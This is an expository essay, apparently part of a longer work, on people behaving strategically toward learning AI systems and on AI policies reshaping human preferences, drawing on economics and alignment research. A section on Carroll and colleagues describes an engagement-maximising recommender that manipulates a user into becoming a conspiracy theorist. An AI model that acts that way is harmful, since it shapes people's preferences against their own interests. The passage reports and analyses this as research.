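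Information about how the algorithm learns made about as much difference to people who didn't expect recommendations as to those who did. This doesn't fit the model well, because if people respond to the algorithm only to improve their own recommendations, the information should matter mainly to those who expect them. Cen and colleagues suggest that people had brought habits from services such as Spotify. People who were helping to measure the public's taste may also have wanted the measurement to reflect their own.

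In the survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally used, 28 per cent did not, and 25 per cent gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because the question asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, which may have prompted some of the answers, and because ChatGPT classified the replies in ten separate sessions whose results varied widely.

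### Training an AI to make fair offers

People will also give up money to influence what an AI learns. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people, with offers from $1 to $6. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 or less cost them at most 15 cents.

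In the first experiment, some of the 213 participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than participants who were told nothing about training. The difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test statistics. A second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI they would face themselves, and each group differed from the people who weren't training an AI by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

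*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, says the results were very similar when participants believed nobody in the study would meet the AI. When the researchers invited people back and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as a habit.

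An AI that learned from the training rounds could easily mistake the wish to influence it for a taste for fairness. Suppose a person receives an offer of $2. Let $f$ be how much she dislikes accepting an unfair offer, in dollars, and let $g$ be what she expects to gain later by rejecting it and so training the AI to offer more. If she follows the softmax rule with $\alpha = 1$, her log-odds of accepting are

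$$2 - f - g.$$

Suppose she has no taste for fairness, so $f = 0$, but she expects that a rejection will raise the AI's offers from $2 to $3 in each of three later rounds, so $g = 3$. The log-odds are $-1$, and she accepts 27 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores her attempt to influence it will infer that $f = 3$ and predict that she would also accept 27 per cent of the time if no AI were learning from her. She would actually accept 88 per cent of the time. If the AI later bargained for her with a stranger, it would turn down a final offer of $2 that she would have been glad to take.

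The learner could find $f$ by watching her make choices that won't be used for training, as long as she believes this, and then find $g$ from how her choices change when they will be used. But people who have already trained an AI may keep rejecting offers out of habit, so it is safer to start with the choices that won't be used.

When people train an AI for others, $g$ can't represent money they expect to receive. It may represent how much they care that the AI treats other people fairly. That is a real preference, and an AI should learn it, but it is about what the AI offers people, not what the trainers would accept themselves.

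Two later studies suggest that adding a term for future gains doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that either they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who would face the AI themselves stood to gain from accepting low offers, because they would get money immediately and the AI would learn to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. They seem to have acted on a general sense of fairness instead of working out how the training would benefit them.

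That fits a caution from Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis. Kool said that participants may not have been thinking about the consequences at all, and that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. If so, mentioning the training would raise $f$ itself in the equation. The learner would still overestimate how often she rejects offers in ordinary life, but knowing her plans for the AI would not help it correct the mistake.

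Telling people about the training may not be enough to change what they do. In a study by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most didn't read the information about how it would use them. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing of the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. People who choose to read such information may already care more about fairness, so reading it may not explain all of the difference. Either way, the learner's data mixes two groups that behave differently, and it may not identify which group each person belongs to.

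### Treating the person as a teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats strategic behaviour as useful. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If she wants coffee, the robot's aim is for her to have coffee, not to have it itself. Both players do better when the robot knows her reward, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without separate instructions to do so.

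In their main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $w$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-w$. The robot initially considers every $w$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $w$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is considering only her own turn would infer that $w$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever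 $w$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

This proves that acting as an expert would alone is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited the other good areas, and the robot performed better afterwards. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning relies on.

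A learner that assumes she is teaching can estimate $w$ more precisely. After seeing two staples, it can rule out any $w$ between about 0.45 and 0.5, because a teacher with $w$ in that range would have made one of each. But if she isn't teaching, ruling out those values is a mistake.

Suppose the robot can ask for the exact value of $w$ before it starts, but asking reduces the payoff by 0.1. After seeing two staples, a robot that takes her choice literally thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that 50 of each would suit her better. Knowing $w$ would raise the payoff it expects by about 0.28, so it asks. A robot that assumes she is teaching has almost ruled out that possibility and doesn't ask. If she was not teaching and $w$ is 0.49, it makes 90 staples and she loses 4.1. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher's choice literally, loses at most the 0.1 deducted for asking.

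Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They compared a literal learner, which responds as well as possible to someone who isn't teaching, with a pedagogic learner, which responds as well as possible to a teacher. If the person isn't teaching, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one, by definition. If she is teaching, the literal learner does at least as well as it would have done without the teaching, because a teacher departs from ordinary behaviour only when this improves the result. Expecting teaching helps when the person is teaching, but literal interpretation is safer when the learner doesn't know whether she is.

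The theory also leaves open how the two players come to understand each other. The best pair of strategies requires perfect coordination in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person. Someone may teach in a way the robot doesn't recognise, just as the music listeners differed over whether to like songs or skip them.

### Hiding preferences from a learner that will use them

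Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person and the AI want the same thing. When their interests conflict, the person may do better if the AI knows less about her. Economists call one version of this the *ratchet effect*, after a problem in Soviet planning. A factory that produced more one year got a higher target the next, so managers held back output to keep their targets low. Martin Weitzman modelled this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

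Suppose an AI sets monthly prices for a service that runs for two months, aiming to earn as much as it can. Half the customers value each month at $10 and half at $6. In the second month the AI will charge $10 to anyone it knows to be a $10 customer. It will charge $6 to anyone it knows nothing about, because selling to everyone at $6 earns more than selling to half of them at $10.

Suppose the price in the first month is $8. A $10 customer who buys gains $2, but she reveals what the service is worth to her and so gains nothing in the second month. If she declines, she gains nothing now and $4 in the second month, when the price is $6. She therefore declines if she gives the second month more than half the weight of the first. The $6 customers also decline, because the price is too high for them. A learner that assumes customers decline only when the price is more than the service is worth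 to them will conclude that nobody values it at $8 or more, when half the customers do.

If customers give both months equal weight, the AI wouldn't learn more by lowering the price. The $10 customers won't buy in the first month until the price falls to $6, and at $6 everyone buys, so the AI can't tell from a purchase who values the service more. If customers gave the second month only three-quarters as much weight as the first, the $10 customers would buy at any price below $7. The AI could then identify them by charging $6.50, which the $6 customers wouldn't pay.

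Announcing the policy, as Lucas advised, achieves nothing here unless something holds the AI to it, such as a law or the deletion of the data. Suppose the AI promises to charge everyone $6 in the second month, whatever they did in the first. If customers believe it, the $10 customers will buy at $8 and the AI will learn who they are. But it would then earn more by breaking its promise and charging them $10, so customers who foresee this will still decline.

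The same effect occurs outside pricing. If an AI that allocates work gives more work to anyone who finishes early, people will learn to finish on time rather than early. If an AI withdraws help from people who can manage alone, they have a reason to look less capable than they are. In both cases the AI may be right about what people do but wrong about what they can do or would like.

### Steering an algorithm that maximises engagement

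People sometimes want an algorithm to learn their preferences but have trouble expressing them, because they also respond to things they would prefer not to see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models such a person as having two decision processes. A deliberate process determines whether she starts watching something, and an impulsive one determines how long she continues. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold her attention longest.

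Suppose that tempting videos keep her watching for 10 minutes on average and worthwhile ones for 4. If she starts everything the algorithm recommends, it will recommend tempting videos. For worthwhile ones to give it more viewing time per recommendation, she has to start tempting videos less than 40 per cent of the time, since $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Each time she refuses one, she gives up whatever enjoyment it would have given her, and the benefit comes later. Shirali proves that there is a critical planning horizon. Someone who looks further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what she values, but someone who doesn't will end up behaving as suits the algorithm.

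The horizon can be long, particularly because other people who do prefer the tempting videos influence what the algorithm recommends by default. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other use, can shorten it considerably. The user can click to show that she doesn't want a video, instead of having to refuse it.

Shirali's results are theorems about an idealised algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves, and no experiment has measured how far ahead real users would have to plan. But the theorems suggest that patient people's clicks reflect what they value while impatient people's clicks reflect what holds their attention, so a learner that treats everyone alike will serve patient people better.

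### Raters of language models

Companies train language models partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. A rater who wants to influence the model has a reason to exaggerate if training combines her ratings with those of people who disagree with her.

Suppose three raters each say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the designers use the average. Two of them want 4 and the third wants 7. If all are honest, the result is 5. If the third rater says 10, the result is 6, which is closer to what she wants. The other two can respond by saying 1, which brings the average down to 4, but now no rating matches what its rater wants. If the designers use the median, the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median is 4 whether she says 7 or 10. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly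 people feel, so it stays at 4 even if the first two hardly care and the third cares a great deal.

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this trade-off is general. Under existing training methods, a single strategic rater can pull a model arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. Methods that give raters no reason to misreport can, in the worst case, do worse than the best policy by a factor equal to the number of raters. Their method, which uses medians, removes most of the incentive to misreport and approaches the best policy as the number of raters and ratings grows, provided the ratings cover enough of the relevant cases.

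These theorems concern what raters could gain. Paid raters who will never use the model have little to gain personally, but that doesn't guarantee honest ratings. The people in the ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet.

### Removing the reason to strategise

A platform that notices users choosing their likes strategically may switch to a signal they control less carefully, such as how long they look at each post. Cen and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that this tends to work only until users find out. Then they change how they scroll and trust the platform less. Waiting before using new data doesn't help either if people care about where the algorithm will end up and not about when. Correcting the data afterwards is also difficult, because people strategise for many different reasons.

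They recommend designing algorithms that people have no reason to manipulate. They call an algorithm *$\kappa$-trustworthy* if it gives users no incentive to strategise and guarantees them an average payoff of at least $\kappa$. The payoff guarantee matters because an algorithm that ignored users' behaviour would give them no incentive to strategise but would be of little use to them. In practice, they suggest offering people a choice of algorithms and direct ways to give feedback.

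In the cat-video example, a "don't show me more like this" button would be enough if the person believed it worked. She could watch the video, press the button and get 29 points, and the platform would learn that she enjoyed the video but didn't want nine more. A button can't solve the pricing problem, because the seller profits from exactly what customers want to hide. Customers will answer honestly only if the seller gives up some uses of their answers, and continues to do so each time it retrains the AI.

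## Whether preferences stay fixed when people are treated differently

The methods described so far assume that a new AI policy changes people's expectations and plans but not their reward function $r$. However, people often care more about a partner who treats them well. If they respond to an AI in the same way, its policy helps determine their preferences, and $r$ is not a deep parameter.

### Three ways a policy can change behaviour

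Lucas's critique concerned expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* adds two other channels, preferences and the social learning of norms. A government policy can change what things cost people, and it can also change how they see the world through any of these three channels.

For example, a fuel tax makes fuel more expensive, so people buy less. They may cut back further because they take the tax as a bad sign and start to save, which is the expectations channel. The tax may make them care more about the environment, which is a change in preferences. Or anger at the government may spread until people join a boycott, which is social learning. In all three cases, fuel sales fall by more than the higher price alone would explain, so it is impossible to tell from sales figures which channel caused the extra drop.

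Social learning tends to be slower, because people react to each other as well as to the policy. It also doesn't have to change what anyone wants, since some people go along with what others do. A learner that sees people become less considerate towards an AI therefore has to consider that they may expect the AI to cheat them, may care less about it, or may have noticed that everyone else takes advantage of it.

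### Returning an AI's trust

In Karpus and colleagues' version of the trust game, the second player's choice depends on her preferences and not on her expectations. She can return her partner's trust, for 70 points each, or keep 100 and leave the partner with nothing. Let $w$ be the value she puts on one of her partner's points, compared with one of her own. She prefers to return the trust if

$$70 + 70w > 100, \qquad \text{so } w > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

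Under the softmax rule with $\alpha = 8$, her log-odds of returning it are $(70w-30)/8$.

Now suppose that $w$ depends on how the AI treats her when she is the one trusting it, so that $w = 0.2 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is again the probability that the AI reciprocates. At $q = 0.25$ her weight is 0.3, and she returns the AI's trust 25 per cent of the time. At $q = 0.9$ her weight is 0.56, and she returns the AI's trust 76 per cent of the time.

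A learner that observed her at $q = 0.25$ would correctly find that $w$ is 0.3, but would then predict that she also returns trust 25 per cent of the time at $q = 0.9$. Inferring her preference has not helped, because the preference it found is the one she had under the old regime.

The mistake could lead designers to reject a good policy. Suppose she and the AI take turns going first, and whoever goes first always trusts the other. If $q$ rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the AI loses an average of 19.5 points when it goes second, because it keeps everything less often. When she goes second, the AI gains 36 points, because she returns its trust more often. Designers who thought $w$ was fixed at 0.3 would predict only the loss.

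### Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner

The rule $w = 0.2 + 0.4q$ is invented, but people do withhold cooperation from partners who take advantage of them, even when doing so costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know that their partner was a program or how long the game would last.

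Two of the programs were extortionate. They played so that, in the long run, their gains over the payoff from constant mutual defection were three times the person's in the strong version and one and a half times in the mild version. The two generous programs played so that they bore most of any shortfall from the payoff for full cooperation. Against all four, a person could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round, and the financial incentive to do so was similar for extortionate and generous programs.

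The students nevertheless cooperated half as often with the extortionate programs.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all 60 rounds | 34 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 40 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten | under 14 per cent | over 63 per cent |
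| Students who never cooperated in the last ten | a third | 1 in 30 |

Each extortionate program earned more than the students it played, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. When a student cooperated 10 per cent less often with the strong extortioner, the student earned about 1.1 cents less per round and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

Hilbe and colleagues think the difference cannot be explained by students having too little time to learn that cooperating benefited them, because the programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

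Some programs were easier to learn from than others, though. After both sides defected, the extortionate programs always defected again, whereas the generous ones cooperated 15 or 36 per cent of the time, depending on the version. After both sides cooperated, the generous programs always cooperated again, whereas the extortionate ones defected 14 or 31 per cent of the time. A student who just copied her partner's last move would therefore have cooperated less with an extortionate program, regardless of how she felt about it. Many students did something close to this, cooperating 81 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. The experiment is good evidence against a model in which people know how the program works and care only about money, but weaker evidence that extortion changed how much they cared about their partner.

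### Fines and bonuses

A policy can also affect people's motives by putting a price on something they used to do out of consideration. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for parents who were at least ten minutes late, then dropped it twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late collections per centre each week.

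| Period | Centres with the fine | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. A model that holds parents' preferences and expectations fixed would predict that lateness would fall under the fine, because the fine made it more expensive.

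Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations cover all three channels. Parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late, and concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. This change in expectations would also explain why lateness stayed high, because parents still believed the centre was lenient. Or they may have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Finally, a late parent does little extra harm if other parents are late too, so lateness may have spread once it became common. Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the information and norm explanations. The effect may also depend on the setting, since people surveyed about an imagined day-care centre say that a fine would make them more punctual.

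Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, built a model of such effects and presented it as a version of the Lucas critique for preferences. Economists usually assume that incentives and social preferences, such as altruism or a sense of fairness, add up independently. In the model, a person decides how much to contribute to a shared project. Her contribution is

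$$a^* = \varphi + s + \lambda_0\,(1 + \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}_{s>0} + \lambda_2 s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the amount that her own return from the project would justify, $s$ is the payment she gets for each unit she contributes, and $\lambda_0$ is the strength of her values. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s>0}$ is 1 if there is any payment and 0 otherwise. The usual assumption is that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both zero. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the mere presence of a payment weakens her values, and if $\lambda_2$ is negative, a larger payment weakens them more. Economists call this crowding out. Positive numbers mean that payment strengthens her values, which is crowding in.

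They applied the idea to an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala (2008), in which 192 German students in teams chose how much, from 0 to 120, to contribute to a team project. Some teams gave a bonus to the member who contributed most.

| Bonus | Contribution if people were selfish | Actual contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
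| 60 | 50 | 53.1 | 3.1 |

If the bonus had not affected people's values, the difference would have stayed at 12, and the average contribution with the large bonus would have been 62. A learner that treated the 12 as a fixed measure of generosity would have overestimated contributions by about 9. This calculation attributes everything above the selfish prediction to social preferences, although some of it may be due to confusion about the game. The remaining 3.1 under the large bonus could also be due to chance.

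A later version of the paper, *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), reviews fifty experiments. Crowding out was common, and crowding in occurred less often. For example, fines can encourage cooperation when members of a group pay to impose them on people who don't contribute. The review identifies four ways incentives affect preferences. An incentive can reveal something about the person who introduced it, suggest what behaviour is appropriate, make people feel controlled, or change how they acquire new preferences.

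One of its examples is the Boston Fire Department, which replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of sick days firemen claimed rose from 6,432 to 13,431 a year. Another is an experiment in which children under two who had received a toy for helping an adult became 40 per cent less likely to help. The experiment is the more useful evidence, because the firemen may have been retaliating in a dispute with their employer.

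More recent research suggests that crowding out occurs in some settings but not all. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives had ended. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) found crowding out among donors, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the finding in 2024. But *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes the earlier evidence on paying landholders to protect nature as mixed.

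### Looking for a deeper parameter

Someone who favours structural models can reply that the learner should also estimate the rule that determines $w$. In the trust game, the rule $w = 0.2 + 0.4q$ stays the same even though $w$ changes with the AI's policy. The numbers 0.2 and 0.4 describe how much the person values her partner's points given how her partner treats her, and they could be the deep parameters. A learner that observes her at $q = 0.25$ and $q = 0.9$ can work out both numbers and predict what she will do at any other $q$.

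This reply explains the extortion experiment well. Suppose people have a fixed dislike of earning less than their partner. A student who cooperated 10 per cent less often with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round but narrowed the gap between them by 1.8 cents. Cooperating less was worthwhile for anyone willing to pay more than about 0.6 cents to narrow the gap by one cent. With a generous program, the student was not behind, and cooperating brought her more money and a more equal result. The same preference leads to different behaviour under the two policies, so the students' preferences need not have changed.

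*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* applies similar reasoning to norms. It models officials who can steal from public budgets. An official's chance of exposure depends partly on how much he steals compared with everyone else. A new budget changes how much the others steal, and so changes his risk, but the rule that determines it stays the same. The paper argues that such social mechanisms are more likely to be stable than the numbers economists usually estimate.

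The paper also disagrees with the usual view of which quantities are deep. People's willingness to work more now and less later helps determine $\beta$ in Lucas's model. Economists often treat this willingness as a basic taste, but the paper treats it as a social norm. It cites Hoover (2009) for the view that some deep parameters belong to the social setting and not to individuals. If so, a learner that studies one person at a time could miss them.

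Replacing a number with a rule gives the learner more to estimate. The two observations at $q = 0.25$ and $q = 0.9$ also fit a person whose weight is 0.3 whenever the AI reciprocates less than half the time and 0.56 otherwise. At $q = 0.6$ she would return the AI's trust 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for someone who follows the original rule. The learner has to see a third policy to distinguish the two rules. It may need to see many more if people also care why the AI cheated them, or whether the AI treats others better.

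The rule itself might change too. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish state-dependent preferences, where the situation determines which of a fixed set of motives matters most, from endogenous preferences, which people acquire through experience and may keep after the situation changes. A learner can handle state-dependent preferences by including the situation in the reward function. If preferences are endogenous, years of dealing with an unreliable AI might lower the 0.2 in the rule, and the learner would need a further rule to describe how the 0.2 changes.

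One way to look for endogenous preferences is to restore the old policy and see whether the old behaviour returns. If it does, the original rule was probably enough to explain the behaviour. If it doesn't, people's preferences may have changed, but so may their beliefs or habits. The same uncertainty applies to the parents in Haifa and to the people who kept rejecting unfair offers after they had stopped training an AI.

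No amount of data can prove that the last rule in such a series is stable under every policy, but designers only need a rule that holds over the range of policies they are considering. They can test the rule by using it to predict behaviour under a policy in that range before they introduce that policy widely. Whether a parameter is deep therefore depends partly on how far the policy will change.

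### Which preferences an AI should serve

An AI that could predict perfectly how people's preferences respond to treatment would still not know what to aim for. If people want one thing under one policy and something else under another, the AI's choice of policy also determines which of these wishes it will satisfy.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to cover changing preferences. A person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she judges events by a reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions she could come to have.

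In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first showing at $-100$, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at $+100$. The total of his ratings as they occur is positive after three showings, so an AI that maximises this total converts him. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time pursue roughly this objective.

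Relying on Bob's original preferences avoids the problem in his case but not in general. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he rates every period as a poet at $-10$.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

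| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives the AI a free hand to shape that judgement |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her old preferences, or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the AI | Rules out helping her to develop better preferences |
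| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still favours clickbait, which pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | The one that designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which it is |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

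ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. Among these, the AI chooses one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another.

In the trust game, this kind of test gives a clear answer, because the AI's policy changes the person's preferences but her old and new preferences agree about which policy is better. Suppose again that the players take turns going first, and compare $q = 0.25$ with $q = 0.9$ over two encounters. The fairer policy raises the person's average total from 110 to 140 points and the AI's from 110 to 126, so she prefers it whether her weight on the AI's points is 0.3 or 0.56. Both policies are also better for her than not playing, which would give each side 60.

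Bob's two sets of preferences conflict, so ParetoUD leaves the AI with nothing to do. Most people would say his original preferences should count for more, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, a student might dread a difficult subject and later be glad that a tutor persisted with it. The reward functions alone don't show which change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgements about influence.

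*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll wrote with Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, goes further and questions whether preferences are the right target. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. Someone may prefer one film to another because it is funnier, or refuse to help a partner because the partner has been unfair. A list of their preferences leaves out these reasons, so it gives little guidance about what they would want in a new situation. This resembles the structuralist's search for something deeper than $w$, except that the paper also considers whether a preference deserves to be satisfied.

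According to the paper, some changes of preference are not very hard to handle. If someone changes her mind because she has learned more, the AI can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But preferences also drift, and people living under oppressive conditions may adapt and stop wanting anything better. In such cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and nobody knows how to weight the wishes of a person's past, present and future selves when adding them up.

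The paper proposes that an AI should instead follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would learn a person's preferences, but would also respect the values behind them, leave room for them to change and avoid manipulating the person. It could tell Derek what a poet's life is likely to be like and let him decide, without having to rank his present preferences against his future ones.

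This approach avoids the need for a single formula, but it still depends on the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate influence, which Carroll and colleagues could not derive from reward functions. Even an honest account of a poet's life affects what Derek wants, and the assistant has to choose what to mention first. The standards would have to specify which ways of changing his mind are acceptable, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about whose preferences should count.

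## Predicting responses without recovering preferences

Designers who only need to predict how people will respond to a new AI policy may not have to know what those people want. They can observe behaviour under several policies and estimate directly how responses depend on the policy. This avoids the assumptions about beliefs, planning and fixed preferences that inverse reinforcement learning needs, but it works best for policies similar to those people have already faced.

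### Treating the policy as an input

The equations Lucas criticised left out the policy that their coefficients depended on. Rawat and Rust point out that a reduced-form model can include the policy as an input if past policies varied enough. This amounts to estimating Lucas's function $\theta(\lambda)$ without a theory of where it comes from.

In the trust game, the log-odds of trusting the AI are $-1.56$ when it reciprocates 25 per cent of the time and $4.13$ when it reciprocates 90 per cent of the time. The straight line through these two points is

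$$\text{log-odds of trust} = -3.75 + 8.75\,q,$$

which correctly predicts 65 per cent trust at $q = 0.5$. The same two observations were enough to recover the value of the outcomes, but here 8.75 is only a slope, and the designers don't have to interpret it.

This is an advantage when the AI's policy changes preferences as well as expectations. The person whose weight on the AI's points was $w = 0.2 + 0.4q$ returns its trust with log-odds of $-2 + 3.5q$. A learner that treated $w$ as fixed mispredicted her behaviour, but a model with $q$ as an input predicts it correctly once fitted to her behaviour under two policies. We don't need to know whether she cares more about the AI or only behaves as if she does.

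The prediction still depends on giving the model the right shape. If the designers fitted their straight line to the percentages rather than the log-odds, they would predict 49 per cent trust at $q = 0.5$ instead of 65. Data from a third policy would reveal the mistake, and with data from enough policies, a flexible model could learn the shape without the designers having to choose it.

"Enough" can be a very large number, though. The AI's policy in the trust game is a single number, while an AI assistant's policy covers every request it might receive. Even ten features with three settings each allow 59,049 combinations. Designers have to summarise the policy in a few features, such as how often the AI makes mistakes or refuses a request. They choose those features by guessing what people care about, so the predictions still depend on some theory of preferences.

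The designers cannot estimate the effect of a feature that has never varied. Their equation therefore cannot predict what happens if the AI starts taking points from people who decline to deal with it, however many values of $q$ they have tried. A structural model can predict this, and its prediction is right if people care only about points, as the model assumes.

### Randomising the AI's policy

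Past variation in policy can also be misleading. Suppose a company gave its most reliable AI to paying customers, who trusted AI more to begin with. In a model fitted to the company's records, their greater trust would appear to result from the AI's reliability. A similar error occurs if designers improve the AI whenever trust falls, because the improvements then coincide with low trust and seem to cause it.

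Randomly assigning policies to users removes these problems, since the groups then differ only by chance before the trial starts. If 500 people face $q = 0.4$, another 500 face $q = 0.5$, and each makes one choice, the true difference in trust is 21 percentage points and the standard error of its estimate is about 3 points.

Economists call this kind of study ex post evaluation. Todd and Wolpin (2023) contrast it with ex ante evaluation, which concerns a programme that nobody has yet introduced and depends on finding a structure that the programme would leave unchanged. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) argues that researchers who only evaluate existing programmes cannot forecast the effects of an untried one unless they try it out in a demonstration programme.

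A demonstration programme can take a government years, but an AI company can give a new policy to 1 per cent of its users within hours. Heckman's exception therefore covers much more of what the company's designers want to know, though it doesn't cover policies that would be wrong to try on anyone.

A trial on a few users can still be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone faced the new policy. Suppose people form their expectations half from their own dealings with the AI and half from what they hear about other people's. The AI reciprocates 25 per cent of the time, and the designers raise this to 90 per cent for 1 per cent of users. Once those users have adjusted, they expect the AI to reciprocate about 58 per cent of the time, because nearly everyone they hear from still has the old policy, and they trust it 79 per cent of the time. If all users got the new policy, they would expect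 reciprocation 90 per cent of the time and trust the AI 98 per cent of the time.

The error can also hide a harmful reaction. If a few automated cars start giving way more readily, other drivers can't tell them apart from the rest of the fleet and have no reason to drive differently, but if the whole fleet changes, drivers may learn to cut in front of all of them. Other reactions arise because people compete for the same thing. An AI that sends a few drivers down a quiet street saves them time, but if it sends everyone there, the street becomes congested. Economists call these reactions general equilibrium effects.

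One remedy is to randomise over whole towns, workplaces or schools, so that people who influence each other face the same policy. Gneezy and Rustichini did this in Haifa, where the fine applied to every parent at a centre. This leaves the trial with fewer independent units, in their case ten centres rather than several hundred parents. This approach also works poorly for an AI whose users exchange experiences online with people everywhere.

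The length of a trial also affects how people behave. People who know that a reliable assistant will disappear in a month have good reason to keep working the old way. And if they know that the results will decide which policy the designers adopt, they may act strategically to influence that decision.

### Decisions that need only part of the answer

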